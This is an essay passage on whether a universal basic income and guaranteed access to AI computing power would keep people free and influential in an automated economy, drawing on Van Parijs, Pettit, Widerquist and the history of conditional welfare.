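A more direct concern is that longer lives could concentrate power. Wareham argues that people who live longer have more time to grow their wealth, which brings political influence. A fortune that grows by 5% a year is 7 times as large after 40 years and about 130 times as large after 100. An heir could keep the same fortune growing, but death often divides a fortune among several children, and longer lives would make that happen less often.

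Davis accepts that dictators might live far too long. A dictator's death rarely ends the regime, however. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. But a new dictator can change course, as happened in China after Mao Zedong died in 1976. If a ruler stayed healthy for centuries, such changes would be less likely, and younger rivals could no longer wait for him to die.

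A government could limit these dangers without denying anyone treatment. Wareham suggests giving poorer people similar access, limiting campaign spending and perhaps considering a cap on personal wealth. Term limits would also help, but they are least dependable in the countries that most need them. China limited its president to two terms until 2018, when its legislature removed the limit by 2,958 votes to 2.

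## Whether an income without work would make people free

A ruler who stayed in power for centuries could still send everyone a generous cheque each month. Whether people living on those cheques would be free depends on what freedom means. Suppose Ana, a former bookkeeper, receives $60,000 a year from the state and needs $30,000 to live decently. Nobody pays for bookkeeping any more, and she has no other income. A minister can cut her payment at any time without giving a reason, but has never done so.

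### Three meanings of freedom

On the simplest view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with their choices. Ana is about as free as anyone can be in this sense. She can say what she likes and spend her days as she chooses.

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs thinks freedom requires the means to do something as well as permission to do it. A penniless person who is allowed to travel to Japan still can't go. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), he defines real freedom as the opportunity to do whatever one might want to do, and argues that society should give the person with the fewest opportunities as many as possible. *Justifying Basic Income?* (Gough, 1996) explains that the word "might" matters because, if freedom meant being able to do what people actually want, a government could make them freer by manipulating them into wanting less. Ana has plenty of real freedom because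 she has both money and time, but only for as long as the payment lasts.

The philosopher Philip Pettit considers people free when nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis", a condition philosophers call non-domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates it with a slave whose kind master leaves him alone but could interfere at will. Ana is in a similar position, because a minister who can withhold one dollar from her can withhold all 60,000. Joseph Priestley made a similar argument about the American colonists in 1769, saying that a power able to make them pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

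| Change in Ana's situation | Less interference? | More real freedom? | Less at the minister's mercy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment doubles | No | Yes | No |
| She stops saying things that annoy the minister | Yes, because a cut is less likely | No | No |
| Courts can overturn cuts that break a published rule | Only if a cut was likely | Yes, because she can plan ahead | Yes |

It seems wrong to call Ana freer because she has learned to keep quiet. This is a good reason to care about the minister's power even if he never uses it. But non-domination can't be all that matters either, because few people would want to live in a state that regulated every detail of their lives, even by fair and well-known rules.

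### The power to refuse

The philosopher Karl Widerquist considers real freedom too vague to justify a UBI, because nobody can measure whether cash gives people more of it than public services or a guaranteed job would. In *Why we demand an unconditional basic income*, Widerquist (2011) bases his case instead on the power to refuse to cooperate with others. People once had this power because they could hunt and gather for themselves. Now that governments and private owners have claimed the land, people without property must work for those who have it. An unconditional income that covers basic needs would let them refuse, protecting a worker from an unacceptable job and a parent from a spouse who controls the family's money.

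AI Pledge for Humanity, a statement with more than 1,000 signatories, makes a similar case for an "AI dividend". It adds that people with a secure income could take risks, such as starting a business or retraining.

A common objection to a UBI is that people who could work should not live off the work of others. Widerquist replies that property owners owe everyone else compensation for taking the land. In *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable?*, Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2019) argue that most income in rich countries is a gift from earlier generations, whose inventions made today's work so productive. They say their case for a UBI does not depend on robots taking people's jobs. Full automation would still make a UBI easier to defend, because nobody would have to work to produce Ana's $60,000.

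While people still have jobs, a UBI may give them less power to quit than its supporters expect. *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* (2025) argues that people judge unemployment by how much income they would lose, as well as by whether they would be poor. In 2022, Danish unemployment insurance replaced 78% of the take-home pay of a single worker earning two thirds of the average wage. If that worker took home $3,000 a month, the insurance would pay $2,340. If a UBI of $1,000 a month replaced the insurance, the worker would have more reason to fear dismissal. Many supporters avoid this problem by proposing to keep unemployment insurance and add a UBI.

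#### When nobody needs the work

Refusing a job can get a worker away from a bad employer, and the threat of refusing may persuade the employer to offer better terms. Under full automation, workers could still stay away from bad jobs, but they could not use refusal to bargain because employers would lose nothing by it.

The power to leave a bad relationship would keep more of its value. A husband who controls the household's only income can make it very hard for his wife to leave, whether or not automation has removed the need for her work. If the state paid each of them separately, she could leave. This is a strong argument for paying individuals instead of households.

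But Ana can't walk away from the state that pays her. A worker who dislikes an employer's rules can look for another employer, but Ana would need another country to admit and support her, and few governments would have a reason to. Widerquist warns that people who control what others need to survive can force them to do "just about anything". That is a reason to want a UBI when employers have this control, but also a reason to worry about a UBI that is everyone's only income, because a government that did not need Ana's work could still want her vote or her silence.

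### Payments with conditions

Governments have often told poor people how to live in exchange for support. Under the English Poor Laws, each parish supported its own poor. From 1662, parish officers could have poor newcomers sent back to their home parish if they seemed likely to need help, even if they had not asked for any. Rothschild's *Security and Laissez-Faire* describes Adam Smith's complaint that this left the poor subject to "the caprice of any churchwarden or overseer". In 1795 Parliament limited removals mainly to people who had asked for relief. But until 1918, Britons who received poor relief could lose their right to vote, so many of the people who depended on the system had no say in it.

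Alabama made aid depend on people's private lives. In 1964 it began to refuse aid to children whose mother had a sexual relationship with an able-bodied man, even if he was not their father and had no duty to support them. By early 1967, the number of children receiving aid had fallen by about 16,000. The US Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1968.

Ephram Nestor lost his Social Security pension because he had once belonged to the Communist Party. He had moved from Bulgaria to the United States in 1913 and paid Social Security taxes for 19 years. In 1956 the government deported him for having been a party member in the 1930s, when membership was legal, and a 1954 law ended the pensions of people deported for this reason. In 1960 the Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four, ruling that workers do not own their future pensions as property.

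Enforcing conditions like these used to require many officials, such as overseers who noticed newcomers and caseworkers who asked mothers about their boyfriends. AI could check every recipient's messages, movements and purchases, and adjust each payment automatically. The government might rarely have to cut anyone's income, because most people would learn to avoid whatever could reduce it.

#### How to limit the danger

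A universal payment gives officials less power over individuals than most welfare does, because nobody has to judge whether a recipient has looked hard enough for a job. If the law also requires equal payments, the government cannot cut a critic's payment without cutting everyone's. It could still make a general cut, like the one that halved Alaska's dividend in 2016.

A legal right to the payment would help too. In 1970 the US Supreme Court ruled that officials must give people a hearing before stopping their welfare payments. This protects people when officials break the rules, but legislators can still change the rules, as Congress did in Nestor's case. Some philosophers would therefore write a UBI into the constitution, which would protect it as long as governments obey the constitution.

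Ana can depend on a payer for her income without being dominated. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at 24 hours' notice. Bob has power over Andrea, but he uses it on her terms. Similarly, citizens who control their government could let it hold the money on their terms. But Ana is only one voter among millions, and a majority might want to punish her, so she would need individual rights as well as a vote.

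Several sources of income would make her less dependent on any one of them. If *n* payers contribute equally, Ana can lose any one of them and still meet her needs as long as her total income is at least

*n*/(*n* − 1) × what she needs.

She needs a total of $60,000 with two payers, $45,000 with three, and $37,500 with five. Her present income would be enough if half came from the national government and half from, say, a city fund or her own shares. Shares might also give her some control over companies.

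The sources must be independent, however, because they could all fail at once if they relied on the same AI company or if one government could block her bank account. In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers to make banks freeze the accounts of people involved in protests that had blocked central Ottawa. Almost two years later, a federal court ruled that the government had not been justified in invoking those powers.

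### Income without influence

Even a completely secure income might leave people with little influence beyond their own lives. Someone could buy nearly anything that machines make and still have no say in what the machines are used for. In 2026, some writers on AI began to distinguish income from agency, meaning the practical ability to start projects, solve problems and affect events.

Liu objects in *Beyond Redistribution* that a UBI compensates people for automation but leaves companies to decide how it happens. Supermarkets, for instance, introduced self-checkout to save on wages by having customers do the work. Liu wants stronger unions and more employee ownership so that workers can influence such decisions. This could help during the transition to full automation, but a fully automated company has no workforce to organise, so people would have to influence it in other ways, such as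 through public ownership or regulation.

Ana could rent AI like everyone else. OpenAI says that a billion people already use ChatGPT. With a capable system, she could design a house or run a research project without years of training, so she might have more agency than she did as a bookkeeper. But her money may not buy access to the best systems if companies keep them to themselves or governments restrict them for safety. A large project would also need machines, materials and permits. And she would depend on a provider that can change its terms or close her account.

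#### A right to computing power

One proposed remedy is to guarantee everyone access to AI and computing power, and perhaps eventually to robots. Altman's "universal basic compute" is similar but would let people resell their share. People who did so would get cash but give up the agency the share was meant to provide. A ban on resale would prevent this, but enforcing it might require the government to monitor how everyone used their computing power, which would threaten their freedom in another way.

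OpenAI supports a more limited "Right to AI". Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right* presents OpenAI's case for making AI a basic service like electricity or clean water, without guaranteeing direct access to the most advanced systems. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the company as saying that people need AI that is "useful, affordable" and protects their privacy, but that some powerful systems may need to stay under control.

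This limit has good safety reasons behind it, since the most capable systems could also help people cause great harm. But it would leave ordinary people with weaker tools than large companies have. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* warns G20 ministers that AI could increase the advantages of established institutions if only the largest can afford the best agents. A basic system would be enough for Ana to teach a child or plan a garden, but perhaps not to compete with a company or fight it in court.

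OpenAI's record on public computing is mixed. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* points out that the company lobbied against a California safety bill that would have created a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, and that was later vetoed. OpenAI may have opposed the bill for other reasons, such as a preference for federal regulation. It is now paying outside groups to work out what a Right to AI would mean in practice, and expects results in 2027.

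A guaranteed share of AI computing power could do a great deal for a person and her neighbours, but it would give her little influence compared with a large company. Suppose a country reserves 10% of its AI computing power for its 250 million adults and divides it equally. A company with 1% of the total would have as much as 25 million of them combined. People would have to pool their shares to match it, so a ban on selling shares would need an exception for pooling.

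*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) extends the concern to elections. It argues that equal votes rest on the assumption that citizens are roughly equally able to make decisions, and that citizens could come to need the best models to take part effectively. The assumption is doubtful, because citizens have always differed greatly in education and access to experts, and equal votes partly protect those who have less of both. But AI could widen these differences a lot. If lobbyists used far better systems than voters, Ana might be unable to tell what a new law would do to her income.

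### Whether anyone could still rise

Laine worries that people would no longer be able to rise by talent and effort. Today, money often isn't enough to succeed, because talented people are scarce, hard to recognise and sometimes unwilling to work for whoever pays most. Laine gives the example of the rocket company Blue Origin, which Jeff Bezos started two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX. Blue Origin was much better funded for most of its history, but SpaceX still overtook it. Once investors can buy as many copies of the best AI engineer as they can afford to run, a founder's talent no longer makes up for having little money.

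Laine imagines the best version of this future as something like a much richer but more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well and almost nothing changes. People would owe their position to what their families owned or did before AGI. Children might boast of an uncle who worked at OpenAI, as aristocrats once boasted of an ancestor who fought in a famous battle.

This would be a real loss, but few people rise far now. The economist Raj Chetty and colleagues found that American children born into the poorest fifth of families in the early 1980s had about a 7.5% chance of reaching the richest fifth, compared with 20% if family background made no difference. One person can also enter the top fifth only if another leaves it. If everyone became richer while ranks stayed fixed, most people could still have more choices than they have today.

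Leisure would be a large part of the gain. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 45 weeks a year spends 1,800 hours at work. If they are awake for 16 hours a day, giving up the job increases their free waking time by about 45%. *Post-Work Socialism* (2022) traces the idea that freedom means release from work through thinkers such as John Stuart Mill, John Maynard Keynes and Van Parijs. Most of them were writing about economies that still needed workers, so freeing one person from work could mean more work for someone else, a conflict that full automation would remove.

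People also want respect. Van Parijs and Vanderborght point out that even with an unconditional income, people would have to earn esteem by doing something useful for others. This might be hard when a machine could do it better, but people admire skill as well as usefulness. Computers have been able to beat the world chess champion since 1997, but the best human players are still famous. Parents, coaches and friends can matter to the people around them without being the best in the world at anything.

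None of this fully answers Laine's main concern, which is influence over the wider world. He expects local status and friendship to survive. He thinks politics may be one of the areas least affected, because most voters will probably want human politicians. People without jobs would have much more time to attend meetings, organise and run for office, and they would have a strong reason to do so if politicians set their income.
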